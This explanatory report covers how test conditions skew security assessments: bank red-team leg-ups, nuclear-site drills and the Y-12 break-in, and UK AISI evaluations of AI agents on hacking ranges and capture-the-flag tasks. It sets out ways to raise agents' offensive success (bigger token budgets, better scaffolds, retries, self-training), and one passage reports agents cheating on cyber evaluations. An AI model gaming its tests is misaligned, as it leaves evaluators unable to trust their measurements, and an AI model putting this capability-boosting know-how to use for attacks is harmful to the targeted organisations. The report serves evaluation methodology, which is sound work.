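Active testing must last at least 12 weeks, whereas DOT&E says exercises and tests typically last one or two. Even 12 weeks is short when a team divides it among several scenarios. The security company mnemonic, which carries out such attacks, estimates in *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* that a red team gets four to six weeks per scenario, while an advanced attacker may spend between six months and two years. Extending the test much further would be expensive. The durations in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) already add up to about 60 weeks, including preparation and follow-up.

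The rules therefore allow a "leg-up". If the testers cannot advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative, the control team may give them information or help to attempt the next stage. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the testers should list likely leg-ups in advance, with a deadline for each and the name of whoever will grant it. The control team may not hand over a flag or switch off a security control.

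mnemonic recommends giving the least help that will get the test moving again. In one test, its team controlled a server and was waiting for a particular administrator to log in, so that it could steal the digital ticket that proved the administrator's identity. The control team could have given the testers a password. Instead, it asked another administrator with the same privileges to log in, and the testers still had to steal the ticket. That gave the bank's defenders a chance to notice the theft.

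### A leg-up worked through

In another scenario from the same test, mnemonic's team imitated attackers who usually break into a web server and leave a web shell, a hidden program that lets them run commands on the server through the web. The bank had only a few suitable servers facing the internet, and after weeks of trying, the team had found no way into any of them.

The control team first gave the testers file paths to pages on the servers that they had not discovered. This was an information leg-up, the mildest kind, and it did not help. The testers then asked for access, arguing that the attackers they were imitating had broken into such servers before and could probably do so again with more time and money. The authority supervising the test agreed, and the control team installed a web shell that the testers had designed. The testers completed the rest of the scenario themselves.

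Suppose that, without the leg-up, the testers had a 10% chance of breaking into a server in the time available and, once inside, an 80% chance of reaching the flag. Their overall chance would be 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. Nine in ten tests would stop at the server, and the bank would not learn from them how weak its defenses were beyond that point. Now suppose that an attacker with a year to work has a 70% chance of getting into the server. If the later stages are no harder for that attacker, the overall chance is 0.70 × 0.80, or 56%.

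The leg-up lets the testers gather evidence about the 80% but not the 70%, which has to come from intelligence about real attackers and could easily be wrong. If the bank's servers were almost impossible to break into, the completed scenario would make an outside attack look much more likely than it was.

The testers therefore have to record each leg-up and the reason for it. Programme officials in the United States could dismiss a break-in because the testers had received inside help. With a good record of the leg-ups, a bank can see, for example, that its servers withstood several weeks of attack but its internal defences failed against an intruder who was already on one of those servers.

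## Nuclear security drills and the 2012 break-in at Y-12

In a force-on-force drill, mock attackers try to reach a site's vital equipment or nuclear material while its guards try to stop them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran such drills at commercial power plants, and the Department of Energy (DOE) runs its own at nuclear weapons sites. American nuclear power plants used to get up to a year's notice of a drill, whereas European banks hide a coming test from their ordinary defenders. If the guards are more numerous or better informed than on an ordinary day, a drill they win understates a real attacker's chances of success.

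### Drills at commercial power plants

Each plant must be able to defeat the "design basis threat", an attack for which NRC specifies the maximum number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. NRC keeps the details from the public. For *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), GAO auditors read the reports of 80 evaluations carried out between 1991 and 2001. Each plant was evaluated about every eight years, and an evaluation could include several mock attacks.

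NRC gave notice so that a plant could assemble a second team of guards to protect it during the drill. Plants also used the time to train, put up fences and add defensive positions. At least 45 of the 80 evaluations involved extra training or stronger defences. The reports mentioned extra guards in only 11 cases, but by an NRC official's count, 52 of the first 55 evaluations used more guards than the plant's security plan provided for, by an average of 80%. A plant could drop the extra guards afterwards, because NRC could enforce only what was in the plan.

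The mock attackers were off-duty guards, guards from other plants, and managers. The guards had trained only to defend plants, and the managers had little training in either defending or attacking them. Some attackers also had a reason to lose, since a successful defence reflected well on the plant. The attackers generally carried rubber guns, so judges had to decide who had been shot, and in one drill the judges could not tell when anyone had fired.

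GAO does not give the size of the attacking teams, but it reports that NRC never tested several of the capabilities in the design basis threat. The official in charge said that if NRC had tested them, the attackers would have won too often and the programme might have been abolished.

Even so, the guards failed to stop at least one mock attack in 29 of the 80 evaluations. Plants that had strengthened their defences or training failed in 10 of 45 evaluations (22%), while plants that relied on their normal defences failed in 19 of 35 (54%).

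If the preparations made no difference, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But they may not have caused the whole gap, because plants chose whether to prepare, and better-run plants may have prepared more. Some evaluations may also be in the wrong group. If 52 really used extra guards, at most 28 can have tested normal defences, so at least seven of the 35 are misclassified. Correcting that would probably widen the gap, assuming that extra guards help.

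NRC (2003) objected that the draft report lacked balance and focused too much on the period before September 2001. NRC had already banned extra guards and barriers from its evaluations in November 2000, but it held only eight evaluations under the ban before suspending the programme after the September 11 attacks. The auditors replied that the replacement programme was still a pilot, so they could assess only the old one.

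### Guards who had seen the test

DOE's drills were stricter. Its mock attackers came from several sites and trained in offensive tactics, and both sides usually wore laser equipment that registered hits. These measures help little if the guards know what to expect.

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes nuclear weapons components and stores enriched uranium. A live test there cost $50,000 to $85,000, so staff simulated attacks on a computer and checked some of them with live tests. On 26 June 2003, the guards faced four mock attacks in live tests. The simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

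The DOE Office of Inspector General reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two of the guards had watched simulations of all four mock attacks the day before the drill. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. Inspectors who watched the same simulations concluded that certain events would have revealed which attack was under way. They were also told that, after the first attack, word had spread among lower-ranking guards about the order of the remaining targets.

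The inspectors judged the results tainted and unreliable. The leak also meant that the results couldn't be used to check the simulations. If the guards had won all four attacks without the leak, that would have suggested the simulations were too pessimistic, but now nobody could tell whether the simulations were wrong or the guards had won because of what they knew.

Current and former guards told the inspectors that such leaks went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which building and wall the attackers would target, and had swapped in the best-prepared guards. Someone would follow the mock attackers as they toured the site beforehand. Guards parked trucks where they could use them as cover, and some disabled their laser gear by removing the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline, so they could not be "killed".

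The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the guard company, denied passing on secret information. They said guards trained hardest for the most vulnerable areas, which were also the most likely targets in a test, so a colleague could mistake ordinary training for a leak. Wackenhut also helped plan the tests its own guards would take.

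### The night of the break-in

At about 4:20 a.m. on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut their way to the building where Y-12 keeps its highly enriched uranium. Oak Ridge Today (2012) names them as Megan Rice, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed. Rice was an 82-year-old nun. They got past a boundary fence without sensors and cut through three more fences around the building. They splashed blood on the walls, painted messages, hung banners and beat on the outside with a hammer, but did not get inside.

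The alarms went off as they should have. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, told Congress that guards should then have arrived within a minute or two, according to the hearing record in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). The actual delay is classified, but the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes what went wrong:

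- A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months.
- An officer inside the building searched with a movable camera, which the rules forbade. The intruders appeared on the screen, but the officer missed them.
- Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Guards took the hammering for maintenance work.
- The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle on the phone, and noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered. He then let them fetch things from their backpacks.

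Animals set off so many false alarms that the guards had grown used to them. Suppose a site has 100 false alarms a day and one real intrusion in ten years. Only about one alarm in 365,000 is real, so a guard who ignores them all will almost always be right. During an announced drill, the same guard checks the alarms because he expects an attack. The drill may show how well guards fight once they know they are under attack, but not whether they would notice an attack on an ordinary night.

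Federal and contractor officials received a daily list of broken equipment and relied on "compensatory measures", such as sending a guard to look when an alarm sounded. Federal officials said they could not insist on repairs under the site's system of contractor self-governance. DOE's chief of health, safety and security, Glenn Podonsky, testified that one of the two broken cameras took 24 hours to fix and the other only needed someone to reset a switch.

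### What the good ratings had measured

Y-12 had an excellent reputation. Gregory Friedman, the inspector general, called it the "Fort Knox" of the department. Yet the assessments made before the break-in used very different kinds of evidence:

| Assessment | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inspection, 2008 | Mock attacks and tests of equipment and procedures | Serious problems |
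| Quarterly reports, from at least 2010 | Contractors' assessments of themselves | Positive |
| Contractor's security rating, fiscal 2011 | Evaluation drafted by the contractor and reviewed by federal officials | Excellent |
| DOE assessment, May 2012 | Alarm system only | High probability of detecting intruders |

The May 2012 assessment was right about the alarms, but a site also needs guards who check them and respond. The 2008 inspection covered much more and accurately identified weaknesses, but its findings were out of date by the time of the break-in. Podonsky said that the site dealt with the weaknesses in 2009 but that the improvements then deteriorated.

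The contractor's assessment of its own work was the least reliable measure of security. In the hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), Representative Loretta Sanchez said that the excellent rating had contributed to an incentive fee of $51 million. A DOE review obtained by Exchange Monitor concluded that the contractors' reporting had given federal officials an inaccurate picture. Earlier, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and its federal managers had both given the lab's security passing marks, but when independent inspectors tested it in 2008, they gave its guards the lowest possible rating.

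The activists' success is evidence that the defence was weaker than its ratings implied, but it doesn't show what skilled attackers could do, because the activists were not skilled. An attacker's chances depend partly on the defence, so an assessor who overrates the defence will underestimate those chances, even if the mock attackers are realistic. A cyber range could mislead in the same way if its monitoring worked better than a real company's.

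The break-in doesn't show that terrorists could have stolen the uranium. The activists never tested the barriers inside the building, and guards might have reacted faster to armed men. According to Friedman, some guards had testified that they might have shot the trespassers if they had seen them clearly. The episode also isn't a direct comparison between a drill and a real attack, because the high ratings rested mainly on self-assessments and nobody had staged a mock attack under the conditions of that night.

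### Why drills have rules, and what has changed

The guards' testimony also shows why nobody can send mock intruders over the fence unannounced. Someone at the site has to know about the test, and a second team has to guard the real material while it runs. The DOE Office of Inspector General, in its *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012), accepted that contractors must sometimes act as "trusted agents", who receive details in advance to keep a test safe and workable.

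Cost is another reason, since a hundred live tests at Y-12's prices would have cost $5 million to $8.5 million. Fixed scenarios also make results easier to compare between plants, or at the same plant before and after a repair. A regulator also has to decide what it can fairly demand of a private company. The NRC described its 2003 design basis threat as the largest that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to meet under existing law. A plant that passes a test based on that threat has met its obligations but could still lose to a stronger attacker.

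Advance notice does less harm if a site has to keep the improvements it makes for a test. DOE also gave its sites up to a year's notice, but it required them to write any upgrades into their security plans, and inspectors returned to check. Sites were then supposed to keep the defence that passed the drill in place every day.

A month after the break-in, an inspector at Y-12 found a copy of the next day's written test, with the answers, in a guard official's patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that the inspectors had sent the questions to the contractor as well as to federal officials, because federal officials at many sites knew too little about guard work to check them. A guard supervisor then circulated the questions as a study aid. The supervisors denied intending to cheat and said they had not noticed that the document was marked as a test, which investigators did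 not believe. The inspectors rewrote the test, and the guard company later lost its contract at Y-12, according to Oak Ridge Today.

DOE's inspectors then began sending test materials in emails that recipients could not forward, and the department introduced mock attacks with little or no notice, which come closer to testing security on an ordinary night. At Y-12, it put the guards and the security equipment under one contractor, had the cameras repaired and reduced the number of false alarms. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* describes how NRC had already rebuilt its programme after 2001 with a revised design basis threat. NRC had also planned to hold drills at each plant every three years instead of every eight.

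Such reforms can fade. At a March 2013 hearing, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), Representative Diana DeGette described a cycle in which an incident leads to tighter rules, a quiet period follows, the laboratories complain about paperwork, and officials relax the rules until the next incident.

Y-12's ratings fell sharply after the break-in. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for the site, rated the managing contractor's security work unsatisfactory (Huotari, 2013, *Y-12 evaluation*). By fiscal 2025, Y-12's contractor was again rated excellent overall and earned 92% of its award fee, according to NNSA's *Y-12 FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026). That rating covers much more than security, and NNSA still based it partly on information from the contractor's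 own assurance system, along with reports from federal offices.

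## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests: how token limits lower the score

The military and nuclear cases don't cleanly measure how a single limit affected a result, and human testers would remember their first attempt when they made a second. An AI agent remembers nothing between attempts unless someone gives it notes, so testers can rerun the same model on the same task with a higher token limit. The UK AI Security Institute has done this with hacking tasks, and its results are direct evidence that limiting an agent's effort can lower its score.

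### Fifty million tokens and a thousand turns

Testers limit how long an agent may work, usually by capping its tokens, time, money or turns (a turn is one pass through the scaffold's loop). Caps keep tests affordable and comparable. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, caps rarely changed the results until late 2025, because many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from a mistake well before they reached the cap.

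The institute and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, checked whether this was still true. Each ran some of its private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, far more than testers usually allow.

The budget of 50 million tokens covers what the model reads as well as what it writes, and on every turn the model rereads the record of its attempt so far. If that record averages 100,000 tokens, 500 turns will use up the budget. A model can also hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the institute used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary when space runs short so that the model can continue. Irregular did something similar.

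Raising the token limit improved the success rates of both older and newer models. The newer models kept improving at limits where the older ones gained little, and they could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. The models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't do those tasks.

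Even 50 million tokens were not enough to show the models' best performance. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed the institute's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, hacking puzzles that an agent solves by retrieving a hidden string. They compared each model's success rate at the full budget with its rate at half the budget, and counted a model as having levelled off if it improved by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. None of the ten models met that threshold.

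### What another doubling buys

The institute found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget:

success rate = a + b × log2(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds *b* percentage points, whether from 1 million tokens to 2 million or from 50 million to 100 million.

As an illustration, the institute imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget has grown 25-fold, which is about 4.6 doublings (log2 25). The success rate has risen by 25 points, so each doubling is worth about 5.4 points. If we measure tokens in millions, the rule for this model is

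success rate ≈ −0.4 + 5.4 × log2(tokens).

This gives about 17.5% at 10 million tokens and 35% at 100 million. To reach 50%, the model would need about 660 million. If a regulator treated 20% as the danger line, the same model would look safe at 10 million tokens and dangerous at 50 million.

The rule can't hold at every token limit. Below about a million tokens it gives this model a negative success rate, and any real curve has to flatten before it reaches 100%. The rule also describes an average over many tasks. On a single task, an agent may have no chance of success until it has enough tokens to finish, and a good chance after that.

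A single long attempt is fairly cheap, but repeating it across many models and tasks is expensive. At the 50-million-token limit, the institute's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. Testing ten models on 71 tasks, with five attempts per model at each task, takes 3,550 attempts, which would cost about $35,500 at $10 each.

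### Cost per success

To judge whether an attack would be worth an attacker's money, Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts cost $10 each and four succeed, the cost per success is $50.

With a very small token budget, hardly any attempts succeed, so the number of tokens used per success is very high. Raising the budget lowers this number at first. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. Both organizations saw this dip on their harder tasks, and the institute suggests that testers use it to choose a budget.

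The dip marks the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success, which may be far below the budget at which the model performs best. Suppose the imaginary model uses its whole budget on every attempt. At 2 million tokens per attempt, each success takes 40 million tokens on average (2 ÷ 0.05). At 50 million, it takes 167 million (50 ÷ 0.30). The total is lowest at a budget of about 2.9 million tokens, where the success rate is only 8%. A criminal who doesn't care which of many companies he breaks into might choose that budget and retry often. A spy who wants one particular network may need long attempts, because a short one will always fail if the job takes 20 million tokens.

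McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several short ones, though not on hacking tasks. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, one attempt with 10 million tokens succeeded 66% of the time, while ten attempts with 1 million tokens each produced at least one success 72% of the time. The advantage of splitting the budget shrank with newer models, and for Claude Opus 4.6 a single long attempt worked better. A test that uses many short attempts may therefore suit older models but underestimate newer ones.

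### Tasks where more tokens hardly help

McFadyen and colleagues also raised the budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, testing six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The starting budgets were at the top of the range that published tests typically use. The last column below shows the average gain per doubling of the budget, because the budgets rose by very different amounts.

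| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
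| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's apparently flat scores are weak evidence of a plateau, because its token budget grew by less than half a doubling and all six models were still improving at the end. SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence that larger budgets help little on some software tasks, because nearly twice as many tokens added only 0.3 points. More than 90% of unsolved attempts on that benchmark ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer, so more tokens would have helped little. The institute also notes that results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, suggest that large budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks.

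McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a task lets the model search, use tools and check its own work. Hacking tasks usually do, because the agent can see whether a command worked and try something else if it didn't. A patient deciding what to do about a headache can't give a model that kind of feedback during a test.

These figures are rough. Individual models differed widely from the averages, the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, and a different scaffold might have changed any of the results. On the hacking tasks, AISI considered its samples large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. Some successes may also have come from cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a larger budget gives an agent more time to find a shortcut as well as a solution.

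Readers often cannot tell whether a token budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for results on these five benchmarks, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, and 42 did not state a token limit.

### Longer attempts on "The Last Ones"

A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill, while "The Last Ones", the institute's 32-step range, requires an agent to combine many. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, with no active defenders. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, which involves mapping the network, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and working out how unfamiliar programs function.

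In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. They found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens. A 59% gain would bring that to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that the institute later reported for the model at 100 million.

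| Model | Token budget | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |

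Folkerts and colleagues point out that the person running the agent needs no particular technical skill to get this gain. Building a better scaffold takes expertise, but anyone with the money can raise a token limit. A 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

Step counts make agents look closer to success than they are. The best attempt in the study by Folkerts and colleagues completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. But those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours that the researchers thought a human expert would need, or 43%. The last ten steps contained more than half the work. (The institute has since raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.)

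The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range twice as often as the first, with the same maximum budget. But each made only ten attempts, and if their true success rates were the same, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower", which the first had never completed, makes a real improvement more likely.

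The two checkpoints also responded differently to the token budget. The institute reported that the older one was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer one levelled off before then, with an average score that was high but below the maximum. The much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off too, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model is stuck or that it has little left to do, and testers have to check the score to tell which.

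By the summer, the range was becoming too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it on average, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

### Why the institute keeps a low cap

The institute also uses its shorter hacking tasks to track progress over time. It measures each task's length by how long a human expert would need, using timed expert attempts for more than a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, meaning that it would complete four out of five similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

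The cap is only a fortieth of what the institute allows on "The Last Ones", and AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. The institute keeps the cap so that new results remain comparable with old ones, and so that it can estimate each model's horizon, the task length beyond which the success rate falls below 80%. The longest task in the collection takes an expert 12 hours. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often, even on the longest tasks, that the institute can't find their horizons.

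Even with the cap, the institute is running out of tasks that the models fail. The collection has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. It solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the cap, so its earlier failures on that task came from the cap and not from a lack of ability.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

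Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. All the models had the same token cap, so a larger token budget can't explain the jump. The institute did not know whether it was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. It had few models to work with, but its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models was left out. METR's results for software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

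### When a cap distorts the trend

A cap that never changes might seem harmless for tracking progress, since it holds every model back. Whether it is harmless depends on whether it holds them all back by the same proportion. Suppose a capped test measures a fraction *k* of the horizon that a model would have with a generous budget:

measured horizon = k × uncapped horizon

If *k* stays constant, the measured horizon is too short but doubles just as often as the uncapped one. If *k* changes, the doubling time is wrong as well. Suppose the uncapped horizon doubles every four months, so that it doubles six times in two years:

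| Fraction measured at the start | Fraction measured two years later | Doublings that the test records | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 months |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 4 | 6 months |
| 1/8 | 1/2 | 8 | 3 months |

Some evidence supports a constant fraction. The institute compared two models whose parameters anyone can download with earlier closed models, and matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5. It reports that these matches stayed the same when it raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks. The cap seems to have held the paired models back about equally, but they came out within a few months of each other, so this is weak evidence about a longer trend.

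Other evidence suggests that the fraction is falling, which would make progress look slower than it is. AISI says recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that tests with a fixed limit can increasingly understate what the newest models can do. Longer tasks also tend to need more tokens, so a fixed limit should lower scores more as models move on to longer tasks.

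A token cap can also make a new model's improvement look larger than it would with no cap, because newer models may be more efficient. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks they could solve. If a new model needs 2 million tokens for a job that took its predecessor 5 million, only the new model can finish under a cap of 2.5 million, though both could finish without one.

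Capped tests seem likely to measure a falling fraction of what models can do, because AISI's comparisons show newer models gaining more from large token budgets. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising the caps changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. Nobody can yet calculate the true doubling time from AISI's tasks, because they aren't hard enough to measure the best models without a cap.

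A test that gets the rate of progress right can still make forecasts late if it understates the level. Suppose a capped test always measures a quarter of the real horizon, and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. The test is then two doublings behind, so models will reach any given danger threshold about nine months before the test shows it. A government that used the measured trend to decide when to prepare would start about nine months late.

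### Zero Energy

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research sections each have their own system of accounts and permissions. The defences include software that monitors each machine for malicious activity, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators.

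*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a task in which the agent started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a network connection, but no user name or password for the company's systems. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the research section's main administrator password, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. The institute gave the agent this goal and no further guidance.

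GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated equipment fault ended its twelfth. At 95% confidence, these results are compatible with true success rates as low as 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models devised experiments to find weaknesses and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

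| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed attempts | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

The much-quoted time of 5 hours and 18 minutes was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

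GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens. If the institute had applied the 50-million-token limit from its capture-the-flag tests, and the model had worked the same way, at least six of the 12 successful attempts would have failed. The 2.5-million-token limit from the horizon tests would have stopped a typical attempt about 3% of the way through.

An error in the range's router let agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This helped the models as a leg-up does in a European bank test, but it was unintentional. The 12 successes therefore don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra could have got that far without the error, or how many more tokens it would have needed.

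Other conditions also differed from a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public could not expect the same results. It had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. But the agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download new tools. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in.

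According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute plans to separate the two parts of the problem in the next version of the range by starting some attempts outside the network and others from a foothold inside it.

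## Capture-the-flag benchmarks: how scaffolds change the score

Unlike a larger token budget, which lets an agent work longer, a different scaffold changes how it works. Capture-the-flag tasks suit experiments on scaffolds because a computer can check the flag and a tester can run the same model on the same puzzle with different scaffolds. On one set of 85 puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o went from solving 26 to solving 79 with no change to the model.

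### InterCode-CTF

The puzzles came from InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 tasks from a hacking practice site for high-school students. *InterCode* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes such puzzles as requiring trial and error, with neither people nor agents usually solving them on the first attempt. In the first published tests, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81. A more elaborate agent, EnIGMA, solved 72 of 100.

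Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, then solved 81 of 85 tasks with a fairly simple agent (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*). Comparing this 95% with the earlier scores of 29%, 40% and 72% exaggerates the improvement, because the teams used different models and Palisade had dropped 15 tasks, mostly ones that relied on internet resources that were no longer available. If none of EnIGMA's 72 successes was among those 15, EnIGMA solved 85% of the remaining tasks.

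The results for GPT-4o alone make a fairer comparison:

| Scaffold for GPT-4o | Attempts per task | Tasks solved out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 1 | 26 |
| Original design | 10 | 43 |
| Palisade's final design | 5 | 79 |

With nine more attempts, the agent solved 17 more tasks. The final design then solved another 36 with half as many attempts, so that part of the gain can't have come from retries.

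The original InterCode-CTF scaffold allowed ten commands per task. It showed the model only its last five commands and cut each result to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade gave the model its full history, longer results, more turns and extra hacking software. They also used ReAct, a method in which the model writes a thought before each command. They considered ReAct their most important improvement, although other researchers had published it before InterCode-CTF came out.

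They then changed one part of their best agent at a time. This agent used GPT-4o for most of its work and a stronger model, o1-preview, for planning.

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o also does the planning | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
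| No enforced format for the model's output | 73 |
| Smaller GPT-4o mini replaces GPT-4o | 71 |

Removing the output format reduced the number of tasks solved more than removing the planning step or two-thirds of the turns did. Without the format, the model more often wrote commands that the scaffold couldn't run. The experiment never removed ReAct, and it probably understates what some parts contribute, because the remaining parts can compensate for a missing one.

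GPT-4o may have seen some of the answers in training. When Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of those tasks may have been easy. Even if all nine came from memory, GPT-4o would have solved 70 tasks with the final design, far more than the 43 it solved in ten attempts with the original.

### What $36 of computing bought

Palisade's engineers improved their agent by hand. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a 2025 study led from Princeton University, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues tested how far an attacker could get by leaving the improvements to the model. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and gave it no outside hints. It solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF tasks at the first attempt. Eight hours on one data-centre chip, costing less than $36, raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative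 terms, to at least 81%, or from about 21 tasks to 29.

The study tried five general routes:

- **Retries:** the agent starts the task again after a failure.
- **More turns:** each attempt may run longer.
- **Revised prompts:** the model reads its failed attempt and writes advice for the next one.
- **Self-training:** the attacker trains the model further on its own successful attempts.
- **Revised workflow:** the model redesigns the scaffold's sequence of steps.

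Revising the prompt helped most, even though the budget allowed at most 15 rounds of revision, compared with up to 33 plain retries. Adding turns stopped helping at about 40, often because the agent kept repeating one command. Training on only 33 successful attempts also raised the score on new tasks, but longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so retrying helped less.

Part of the 40% comes from a different way of counting. The baseline allows one attempt per task, whereas the improved figure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Counting any success suits an attacker who can study a copy of a program at home and restart it at will. A live login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, so the first attempt matters most there. Wei and colleagues found smaller gains when attempts were limited in this way, and they recommend assessing the two situations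 separately. None of the seven earlier evaluations they compared had tried the last three routes.

### When outside teams brought their own agents

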